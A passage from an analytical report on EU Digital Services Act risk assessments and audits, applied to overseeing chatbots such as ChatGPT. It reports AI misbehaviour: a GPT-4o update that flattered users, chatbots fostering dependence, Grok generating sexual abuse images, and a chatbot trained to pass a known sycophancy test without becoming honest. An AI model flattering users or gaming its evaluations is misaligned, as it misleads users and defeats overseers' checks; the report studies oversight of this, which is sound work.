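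Other companies use variants of the same method. Facebook scored 122 risks before and after controls, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*. Google (2025) works in six steps: it classifies risks, identifies them, assesses them before safeguards, assesses its "preparedness", identifies further measures and reports the results.

Sekwenz and colleagues propose a more detailed procedure, structured as a decision tree. An assessor first splits the platform into subsystems, such as ranking and moderation, and asks whom each could affect. For each right at stake, the assessor records whether the interference is justified, how serious it is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The team refined the tool in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts. The workshops were a reasonable test of the design, but they don't establish that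 the tool finds risks that companies miss.

The team also notes that risks can compound when subsystems interact. OpenAI, for example, blamed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update on the combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An assessment that rates 15 areas separately could easily overlook such a problem.

### What reviewers found

When the first reports became public in November 2024, some companies released their 2023 assessment and others their 2024 one (Bernard 2025, *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*). Most published their 2025 assessments a year later. A fourth round was due to become public in late November 2026 if companies kept to the same timetable. The Commission cited Meta's fourth reports on 3 December 2026, so Meta had completed them by then. Vergnolle, writing the same day, counted three reports from X.

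ECNL reviewed the first three rounds of risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Each report ran to more than 100 pages. The later ones were better organised, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content. For example, TikTok listed the five fundamental rights it considered most relevant and rated the residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium". It did not explain which of the five were most affected, or how severe or likely the effects were.

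The figures that companies did supply often measured something narrower than the claim they were meant to support. X reported that users had appealed about 2% of the posts it labelled as having restricted reach, and that 1% of those appeals succeeded. X took this to indicate roughly 99% accuracy. For every 10,000 labelled posts, that means 200 appeals and two reversals. The other 9,800 labels may have been correct, but the appeals provide no evidence either way. ECNL adds that a single label cannot show that X's measures against illegal content work as a whole.

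TikTok reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. In the first half of 2025, it restored 43% of the items whose removal users had challenged, or about 1.3 million of more than 3 million. YouTube reversed about 51% of decisions, or 247,357 of 483,750. ECNL faults both companies for not discussing these figures in their risk assessments. TikTok's two figures could both be right, and its risk assessment would have been a sensible place to explain how. People mainly appeal decisions they think are wrong, and if TikTok had made 65 million automated removals, 1.3 million mistakes would still leave it 98% accurate.

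For overseers of chatbots, ECNL's most important finding is that none of the five platforms gave information about algorithms used for anything other than moderation, although Article 34 requires them to consider their recommender and advertising systems. The risk assessments therefore revealed very little about what the platforms' feeds were optimized for.

A second review reached a similar conclusion. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined how the reports published in late 2025 dealt with elections and public debate. The two groups rated each company on four benchmarks, using a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong".

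| Company | Examines its own design as a source of risk | Takes a broad view of public debate | Lets outsiders assess its safeguards | Explains its governance and use of outside advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
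| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above "Limited", the middle of the scale, on any benchmark. Companies mostly blamed bad actors who misuse a neutral platform and paid less attention to the effects of their own ranking. They gave no baseline figures or rates of amplification, and they did not compare the safeguards they chose with alternatives. The ratings are the judgement of two advocacy groups that want platforms redesigned, but anyone can check whether the figures are missing.

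The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk I* also found significant gaps between Meta's and TikTok's public claims about their safeguards and internal documents released in American lawsuits.

The reports are also hard to compare over time. Bernard found that companies were still changing their categories, data and calculations in 2025. A drop in a risk rating could therefore reflect a safer service or a new formula. Bernard also found that X continued to redact many of its moderation figures. YouTube had removed gender identity from its hate speech policy and LinkedIn had dropped its rules against misgendering, but neither company discussed the change in its report.

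Regulators have done little to standardise the reports. In 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published a summary of the first round. They described common risks and safeguards but expressly declined to set standards or judge compliance. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of that summary, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and use more outside research.

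### What the Commission found inadequate

The Commission has set clearer expectations through enforcement. It issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, charging X €120 million over transparency duties, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. On 28 May 2026 it issued its second, fining the online marketplace Temu €200 million in the first such penalty over a risk assessment.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Temu's 2024 risk assessment for relying on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service. The assessment seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to encounter illegal products, and it did not properly examine how Temu's recommender systems and influencer promotions could spread those products.

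The Commission could assess exposure without relying on Temu's account. An independent organisation bought products from the site and tested them. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to serious risks, such as harmful chemicals or parts a child could choke on. Customs and market surveillance authorities supplied further data.

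Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* (2026) reports that Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it concerned the company's first risk assessment, not its current systems. The timing does not excuse the assessment, but such delays are a problem for oversight. The Commission opened proceedings in October 2024 and took 19 months to reach a decision, by which time a chatbot company might well have retired the model in question.

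On 26 October 2026, the Commission accepted an action plan from Temu. Under the plan, Temu will use "reliable metrics" to check whether its safeguards reduce risk and will examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Temu has four months to carry out the plan and must produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November (EconoTimes, *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan*, 2026).

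Assessing a risk and reducing it are separate duties. On 17 November the European Commission announced a further preliminary finding that Temu's product checks, moderation and penalties for sellers were ineffective (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

A chatbot company's risk assessment could have the same faults as Temu's. It could rely on generic evidence by citing general research on sycophancy without testing the company's own model. It could neglect design by discussing harmful users at length while ignoring the model's reward signals. Underestimated exposure would be harder to establish for a chatbot than for a product such as a charger, which passes or fails a safety test, because no law specifies how often a chatbot may agree with something false.

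*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which the Commission says produced billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk was, or sufficiently examined tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as faking public figures' endorsements of investments.

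Meta had at least identified the risk, but the Commission objects that the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly reports and that Meta failed to learn from experience. Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply, so the finding may not stand. If it does, a company could not satisfy the law by reporting the same risk every year with much the same safeguards. For a chatbot, a consistent yearly measure of sycophancy would then be more useful than a rating, since anyone with access could see whether sycophancy was falling.

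### Who gets to read an assessment

A journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk assessment on 26 September 2023, twelve days after the Commission received it. The Commission refused. X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed, and the journalist complained that key parts were missing.

The case went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission had applied a general presumption of confidentiality, which allowed it to refuse access without reviewing the document line by line. It argued that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests, disturb the Commission's investigation and make companies less willing to cooperate. It later added that public reactions could interfere with the auditors' work.

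The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission's refusal to give public access to companies' risk assessments was maladministration (*Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, 3 November 2025). The DSA requires companies to publish these assessments even during an investigation, so they can't be entirely confidential. Companies may also publish them before the deadline. The Commission had itself announced details of its case against X before the audit was finished, which weakens the argument that disclosure would disturb the investigation.

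Anjinho recommended that the Commission review the document individually and release as much as possible, including passages that X had redacted. The Commission had until 3 February 2026 to respond with a detailed opinion. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to release a document. The Commission has meanwhile adopted rules that let it presume documents in DSA procedures are confidential, and two cases before the EU's General Court challenge those rules.

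The dispute matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI may not have to publish its first assessment until about April 2028. If the Ombudsman's view prevails, a journalist could request the assessment in early 2027 and receive at least part of it while the model it describes is still in use. Even then, the published text may contain little information. A contributor to Lawfare notes that legal departments tend to limit public reporting to what the law requires.

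### Grok and the problem of scope

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used short instructions to have Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, alter photographs of real people, including by undressing children and putting them in sexualised positions. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated, and users spread, at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on the platform.

According to Vergnolle, none of X's three yearly reports assessed Grok or mentioned it as a potential risk. That is understandable for the first report, which described X in July 2023, before Grok launched that November. The omission is harder to defend in the third report, which covered the year to June 2025, when Grok was already part of the platform.

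Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, identified three variants of Grok, and concluded that Grok belonged in X's risk assessment because it was either part of X's service or one of its "related systems". X might argue that Grok is a separate product, which people can also use in its own app. But Vergnolle's conclusion seems right for the version that edits pictures under posts on X, whatever one thinks of the separate app. X now also uses Grok to help rank and moderate posts, which makes it even less plausible to treat the chatbot and the platform as separate.

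The episode shows that reviewers who work from the published reports may not notice that a company has left out one of its riskiest products, even when the report is well organised. *From First to Second Iteration* found X's report as good overall as any other and praised its clear structure. The reviewers were examining elections and public debate, so they had no particular reason to look for an image tool.

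The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026 and extended its older proceedings on X's recommender systems. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission is examining, among other things, whether X carried out and submitted a separate risk assessment before it deployed Grok functions that significantly affected its risks. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026.

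That question may matter more for chatbots than the yearly report. An image editor that can undress people is a new function by any ordinary reading, so X's case should be relatively easy. A model retrained with a slightly different reward signal is harder to classify. The dispute is over which changes require an assessment, since companies can carry them out between yearly reports. According to Bernard, Meta said in 2025 that it had assessed the risks before relaxing its hate speech rules.

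### Generated answers in search engines

Google took a broader view of its service than X did. Its 2025 report includes about a page on AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, among the year's highlights for Search. Bernard calls Google an exception in a year when platforms added surprisingly little about generative AI. Google therefore treats model-written answers as part of the search engine it has to assess, which is a useful precedent for ChatGPT.

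The Commission sought information from Microsoft beyond the company's yearly report. In May 2024 it demanded internal documents and data about Copilot in Bing, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, because the company had not supplied them in an earlier reply. The Commission's concerns included false answers, deepfakes and the manipulation of voters. It could demand similar documents about ChatGPT without waiting for OpenAI to decide what its assessment should cover.

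### China's filings

China began with recommender systems and later applied similar duties to chatbots. Under its rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms within ten working days of launch and file a self-assessment. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. In August 2023, interim measures for generative AI extended the registration duty to chatbots that can influence the public in the same way and required a security assessment.

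In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for human-like companions. The draft would bar providers from designing services to make users emotionally dependent or to replace human contact. It would also require a security assessment when a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

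This approach comes closer to regulating the optimization target than the DSA's list of risks does, but a company can easily satisfy a ban on a design goal on paper. Meta's heart-trained chatbot gained most in conversations such as companionship, which could happen without anyone writing "emotional dependence" in a planning document. The regulator would still have to examine rewards and results. The public can't easily check the regulator's work, because the public register contains only short descriptions of the algorithms, not the full self-assessments.

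### What would make a chatbot assessment informative

Suppose OpenAI had used X's method to assess the risk of sycophancy in April 2025. It could have listed offline evaluations, A/B tests and expert testers as existing controls, and might well have lowered its rating of the residual risk because of them. But OpenAI had set up none of these to detect sycophancy, so the rating would have been wrong even though the list of controls was accurate.

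A more useful assessment would begin with the reward signals. For each one, the company could explain what it scores, what instructions human raters received, how much weight it carries and what has changed since the last report. Weights are hard to interpret alone, so the company should also report what happens when it removes a signal or changes its weight. Meta's experiment with hearts, which measured how far helpfulness fell as their weight rose, is an example to follow. Overseers can use such figures to see what the company gave up to please users.

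The DSA allows a company to redact confidential information from the public version, so if OpenAI objects that the weights are trade secrets, it could give the exact weights to the Commission and publish only the measured effects. A more serious objection is that retraining a model for each comparison is expensive. It might be enough to require the comparison only for signals that come from users' reactions, such as hearts, thumbs-up ratings or return visits, because these are the most likely to reward flattery.

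The assessment should also cover how the company chose which model to release. An overseer would learn almost nothing from a statement that the company tests every model with users before launch, since that would be true of most large chatbot companies. For each major release, the company could list the measures it compared, the results, and any objections it overruled. For the GPT-4o update, this list would have included the testers' unease and made clear whether return visits counted in the decision.

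Sycophancy can be measured, provided the company describes the test. One simple method is to ask questions that the chatbot normally answers correctly, have a simulated user insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the chatbot gives in. If it gave in 2% of the time after one objection and 20% after ten, a company could truthfully report only the first figure and omit the more worrying one. The report would need to specify the conversation length, the model version and whether memory was on. It should also break the results down by language, given ECNL's complaint that feed companies paid too little attention to differences across the EU.

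Complaints would be a poor substitute for this test, because people who receive undeserved praise may give it a thumbs-up, whereas people whose posts are removed have a reason to appeal. If a chatbot company followed X's example and inferred accuracy from the small number of successful complaints, it could miss almost all sycophancy.

Dependence is harder to measure. Averages are likely to conceal it, because most people use a chatbot for ordinary tasks. If one in a thousand of the 185.6 million Europeans who use ChatGPT search each month became dependent, that would be 185,600 people, yet a company might still rate the probability as low. Reporting how much time the heaviest users spend, and how that changes after an update, would help. Heavy use alone is weak evidence of dependence, since a programmer may spend all day with a chatbot for good reasons. The company would also have to ask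 a sample of heavy users whether they had tried to cut down and failed, or were seeing less of other people.

All of this assumes that the company includes the right product and selects the right measures. Under a narrow reading of its designation, OpenAI could leave out purely social conversations, where dependence is most likely to arise. For the conversations it included, it could simply report the figures it already collects. It could do both in good faith. TikTok offered its number of proactive removals as evidence that its moderation worked, but nobody could tell whether it did without an estimate of how much illegal content remained.

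ECNL and *From First to Second Iteration* both call for the Commission to specify what data companies must disclose. That would be a clear improvement, especially if the measures stayed the same from year to year. But once a company knows the exact test for sycophancy, it can train its chatbot to pass without making the chatbot more honest elsewhere. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some test questions secret and changing them regularly.

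Even with a required list of metrics, the company would still run the tests and supply the numbers. With Temu, the Commission could buy chargers and have someone else test them. Outsiders could count Grok's images because they appeared on a public platform, even though X had left the chatbot out of its reports. Private conversations don't provide comparable public evidence, so a company could overlook or leave out a serious harm without outsiders being able to tell.

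## Independent audits paid for by the company

Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly audit as an outside check on what companies report about themselves. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the law's most significant innovations for making platforms' disclosures reliable. Auditors have found many faults so far, mostly in procedures such as notifying people on time, but their reports reveal little about what the algorithms do.

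### What an Article 37 auditor does

First-round auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than past financial results. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) describes the standard's five techniques for gathering evidence. Inspection means examining records, settings or samples of code. Observation means watching staff carry out a procedure. Inquiry means questioning people who know the system, usually managers. Confirmation means getting evidence directly from a third party, and re-performance means independently repeating a procedure.

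Suppose a platform claims that two engineers must approve any change to its ranking weights. An auditor could read the approval log, watch an approval, interview the head of ranking and try to push through an unapproved change in a test environment. If all four checks went well, the auditor could be fairly sure that the rule works, but it still wouldn't know how the weights affect anyone's feed.

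The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The auditor can access the company's IT systems and testing environments. It must always test internal controls, such as the two-engineer rule, and analyse the evidence on every duty. But it must test the algorithm itself only if it reasonably doubts the evidence or considers a test necessary.

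Before the audit begins, the company also gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases its criteria on them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first reports. They show how each company interprets the law, but a company that sets an undemanding benchmark passes more easily.

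The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty. "Positive" means the auditor has high but not absolute confidence that the company complied. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor adds remarks on the benchmarks or suggests improvements. "Negative" means the company did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, it must explain why.

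A company may refuse to carry out the auditor's recommendations, but it must then explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken, according to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

### How auditors checked the same duties

Solarova and colleagues read four first-round audit reports, about 180 pages in all, covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The team compared how the auditors checked three duties that depend on algorithms.

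| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Said YouTube separated minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users stated; Meta showed no advertisements to those who said they were minors | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, so left age detection unexamined |
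| Do not target advertisements by profiling with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested a filter that blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

EY used different checks for YouTube and for Meta's platforms, so differences between audit firms don't fully explain the variation. But its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two services work differently and attract different users.

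The team says these audits lack technical depth. YouTube's auditors came closest to testing behaviour on recommender settings, because they looked at what the system recommended, but they did not report how much a user's choice mattered compared with everything else YouTube knew about that user. TikTok's keyword filter might stop an advertiser from naming diabetes, but it would not show whether the system had found people with diabetes through the videos they watched.

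Auditors also risk relying on inaccurate information from the system they are checking. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor that only checked that TikTok displays explanations would have missed that these were false.

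The most troubling pattern is that an auditor's candour can hurt its client. KPMG admitted that it could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period, and TikTok got a worse result. YouTube got a positive conclusion based on an accuracy claim that had no published figures to support it. An auditor that wants to please its client therefore has a reason not to look too closely.

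Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than they disclosed. The team also favours another method, behavioural testing with simulated users, so it might emphasise what traditional audits miss. But a reader of the public reports cannot tell a thorough check from a superficial one.

### The second and third rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round of audits. KPMG sells these audits and so has an interest in presenting them as a maturing practice, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports. Auditors gave 19 services a negative overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site, received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

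One failed duty is enough for a negative opinion, so these results sound harsher than they are. Across individual duties, 79% of conclusions were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. A year earlier, the figures were 72%, 17% and 11%. Both sets add up to 100%, so they leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor withholds a conclusion that would have been negative, the percentages improve even though the platform has not changed.

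Auditors faulted services much more often on some duties than on others. They gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions on content they had reported. Late notices are easy to prove because they are timestamped. Only 5% of conclusions on the duty to identify and assess systemic risks were negative, while 45% were positive with comments. Auditors gave no conclusion on that duty for 18% of services.

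Auditors reached no negative conclusions on recommender systems, down from between 13% and 25% the year before, depending on the duty. They remarked that many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight different parameters, which is the information that would reveal most about a feed's optimization target, but they did not treat this as grounds for a negative conclusion. Auditors can object to engagement features, however. They gave one service a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

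The third round of audits began to appear in late November 2026. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists additions to the round's scope, including a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. It also describes the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as likely to influence the audits.

According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, some reports were still missing on 1 December. In one that had been published, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's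 guidelines, which gives auditors a benchmark that the companies did not write. An auditor of ChatGPT would need a similar outside benchmark for sycophancy.

### X changes its auditor

FTI had also audited X in the first round, while the Commission was investigating the platform. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

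FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. X also counted its policy of leaving some borderline posts up with limited reach only as a safeguard, when FTI expected it to consider that leaving them up might create risks too.

X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the second round. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

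BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Auditors who follow this advice withhold their judgement where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

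X (2025), in its reply to the second audit, lists ten duties on which BDO formed no opinion, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks. BDO made no recommendations. X adds that the overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" without those ten. According to KPMG, BDO instead gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any duty. This seems inconsistent with the Commission's rules, which reserve a negative opinion for a company that has failed at least one duty.

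BDO examined another 14 duties only on paper because it had observed no occasion on which they applied. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X probably had such users in the ten months covered, and a review of its written procedure would not have revealed a failure to identify them.

By early December 2026, the Commission had still not decided its case on how X handles systemic risks. Scott and Jahangir report that X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledges that AI features make sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but mostly treats such images as made elsewhere. An auditor that followed the industry group's advice would not challenge that claim, despite the Commission's investigation of Grok.

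### Paying the auditor and choosing it

Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which an auditor's dependence on the company biases its findings. Article 37 forbids fees that depend on the result and bars the auditor from selling the company related services until 12 months after the audit. The auditor may still sell it unrelated services, such as tax advice, and will usually want to be hired again.

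Auditors can criticise the companies that pay them. X was paying FTI when FTI criticised it, and Pornhub received a second negative conclusion from the same firm. The many negative findings on notices and complaints also show that auditors don't approve everything a client does. But X was free to replace a critical auditor with one whose industry group had already advised withholding such conclusions.

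Some EU audit regimes require companies to change auditors periodically. A limit shorter than the ten years in Article 37 would keep companies and their auditors from growing too close. But on its own, it would have helped X, which wanted to replace its auditor, FTI, after one year. A fixed term of perhaps three years that the company could not cut short would have protected FTI better.

Public funding would end the direct payment from company to auditor. The Commission already charges very large services a yearly fee for supervising them, and it could collect the cost of audits similarly. Solarova and colleagues mention publicly funded audit bodies and adversarial auditing as overlooked options. In adversarial auditing, one team might try to disprove another's findings. A public body would still need specialists who understand the systems, and it would compete with the companies it audits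 to hire them.

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to appoint the auditor and bill the company, because the company's power over the auditor comes mainly from its ability to choose another one next year. Stricter bans on auditors selling the company other services would also help, but would leave that power intact. Neither change would ensure that an auditor tests an algorithm thoroughly, since the same firm checked YouTube and Facebook quite differently.

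### Auditing a chatbot release

An auditor would be well suited to checking how a company decides to release a chatbot, because companies create records when they approve a launch, run tests and respond to warnings, much as they do when they approve a payment. The auditor could compare these records with one another and with what staff remember.

| Company's claim | How an auditor could check it | What would remain uncertain |
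|---|---|---|
| A named executive approves every launch | Match approvals with the log of models that users received | Whether the executive read the evidence |
| A failed sycophancy test blocks the launch | Feed a failing result into the release system and see what happens | Whether the test detects the sycophancy that users encounter |
| Staff record testers' warnings | Interview testers privately and compare their notes with the launch file | Whether testers noticed the problem |
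| Return visits play no part in choosing a model | Read the launch criteria and test results, and question those who decided | Whether a figure that nobody wrote down influenced them |
| The chatbot does not flatter users | Repeat the company's tests on the released model | How it behaves in other conversations |

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows both the value and the limits of such checks. An auditor with the launch file could have noticed the missing sycophancy test and the testers' unease, which would have been valuable evidence. But an auditor who asked only whether OpenAI followed its procedure might well have found that it did, and the launch could have received a positive conclusion even though the procedure was inadequate.

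An auditor could now check whether OpenAI keeps its promises to test models for sycophancy and block launches that fail. But if no launch failed a test during the year, an auditor that followed BDO's approach to X would review only the written rule. A better audit would run a model known to be sycophantic, such as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, through the release system and check that the system blocks it.

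An auditor would have to sample a chatbot's answers to establish that it does not flatter people, because no document can show this. Suppose the auditor drew 300 answers at random from real conversations and judged none of them flattering. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditor could therefore be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day could still give up to a million flattering ones.

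Even this modest result depends on the auditor being allowed to read private conversations and being able to recognise flattery in a single answer. The Commission's rules give auditors access to the personal data they need and require their samples to take account of personalisation and vulnerable groups. But an auditor who sees only one reply may think it merely kind when it is the tenth in a row to endorse a bad plan. Sampling whole conversations would solve part of this problem but intrude more on users' privacy.

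The audit must also relate to a duty in the DSA. If OpenAI lists its sycophancy test as a safeguard under Article 35, the auditor has to judge whether the safeguard is reasonable, proportionate and effective, and compare the risk before and after it. But if OpenAI treats purely social conversations as outside its designation, the auditor would first have to challenge the scope of the assessment.

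### A yearly audit of a product that changes monthly

ISAE 3000 grew out of financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow unless someone changes it. Solarova and colleagues consider this assumption the most fundamental weakness of traditional audits of algorithms. A feed keeps learning from new data, so the findings of a check in March may no longer hold in June. A chatbot's parameters may stay fixed between releases, but each release can behave differently from the last.

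Under the Commission's rules, the auditor must finish its first report on ChatGPT within a year of the duties taking effect. If OpenAI released a new version every four weeks, the audit would cover 13 versions, and an auditor that chose three at random for close testing would have a 23% chance of including any particular one. The sycophantic GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, so an auditor arriving months later would have found it only in the records.

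Part of the solution is to audit the release process, which changes less often than the model. The auditor could check the approval records for all 13 versions at little cost and run expensive tests on only a few. OpenAI would also need to keep a working copy of each version, with its system prompt, so that the auditor could still test it after OpenAI withdrew it. The DSA's duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment doesn't clearly cover the model itself.

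Auditors must also check whether a company correctly identified which new functions needed a risk assessment before launch. Albert found that at least three first-round auditors, those of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer policies on when to do one, but none of them named a feature that should have had one. An auditor of ChatGPT would have to go further and decide whether a specific change, such as a new reward signal based on thumbs-up ratings, needed an assessment.

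### Proposals for outside audits of chatbots

In December 2025, more than 40 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other chatbot companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. They asked the companies to let independent third parties, including academics and civil society groups, evaluate models before release and publish their findings without needing the company's approval or fearing retaliation.

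This would address two weaknesses of Article 37 audits. The evaluators would examine the model's behaviour while the company could still fix it, and the company could not delay or edit an unwelcome result. But a letter has no legal force of its own, even if the attorneys general can sue companies under consumer protection laws.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence to place in an audit of the most advanced developers' safety and security. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to withstand deliberate deception. The levels would also help readers of DSA audits, because a "positive" conclusion currently looks the same whether the auditor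 tested an algorithm or checked for a settings button.

Lawmakers have adopted more modest requirements. The DSA audit is mandatory for ChatGPT, but it takes place after launch and starts from OpenAI's own benchmarks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to have independent outside evaluators assess models that may pose systemic risks, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to disclose how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire an auditor.

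## Tests with scripted accounts and simulated users

An auditor paid by a company may never test the company's algorithm, but outsiders can run tests without asking the company. In a behavioural audit, researchers choose the inputs to a system and record its outputs, without access to its internal workings. The inputs to a feed come from accounts that follow a script, while the inputs to a chatbot are questions or whole conversations, often with a second language model simulating the user.

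### Building a scripted-account audit

Solarova and colleagues work through an example of how to test whether a platform shows minors fewer personalised advertisements than adults. The researchers would create two sets of accounts that differ only in age, 14 to 17 in one and 18 to 25 in the other. They would spread genders, countries and interests such as gaming or fitness evenly across both. Each account would first search for and watch videos on its interest, to give the platform data to learn from. It would then use the feed for up to an hour a day for 20 days while software recorded what appeared. The researchers would count the advertisements that matched each account's interest and compare the minors with the adults, who serve as the control.

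The proposed decision rule needs tightening. Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the minors see significantly fewer matching advertisements. With only a few accounts in each set, hardly any difference would be statistically significant, so the researchers would accuse almost every platform. They would also accuse a platform that showed gaming advertisements to everybody and profiled nobody. Adding some minors' accounts with no gaming history would solve the second problem by showing how many gaming advertisements minors see anyway.

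TikTok tries to detect bots, so auditors have to disguise their accounts. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used software that made automated browsing look human. Each bot watched about 500 videos a day for roughly a week, in sessions of around 100. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) connected its accounts through residential internet addresses so they would pass as American households, and used a language model to identify each video's topic and stance from its description and transcript.

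### What scripted accounts have found

Researchers know everything a scripted account has done, so they can use it to check what a platform tells its users. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos with each account's actual behaviour. For 34% of the videos recommended to one account, TikTok cited comments the account had never made. TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country. The test proved that many explanations were false, but it could not show why TikTok had recommended those videos.

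In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can steer TikTok's feed. They used the mobile app, which most earlier audits had avoided, and cloned accounts so that several copies started from the same history and then used different controls. The feed responded, and marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, though TikTok had made the option hard to find in the interface. Once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the unwanted topic again came to dominate many of their feeds.

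How much the recommender affects what people watch is harder to establish. If a bot follows YouTube's recommendations and ends up watching partisan videos, the recommender isn't necessarily responsible, because the kind of person the bot represents might have chosen even more partisan videos unaided. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024) presents a method for separating the recommender's effect from users' own preferences.

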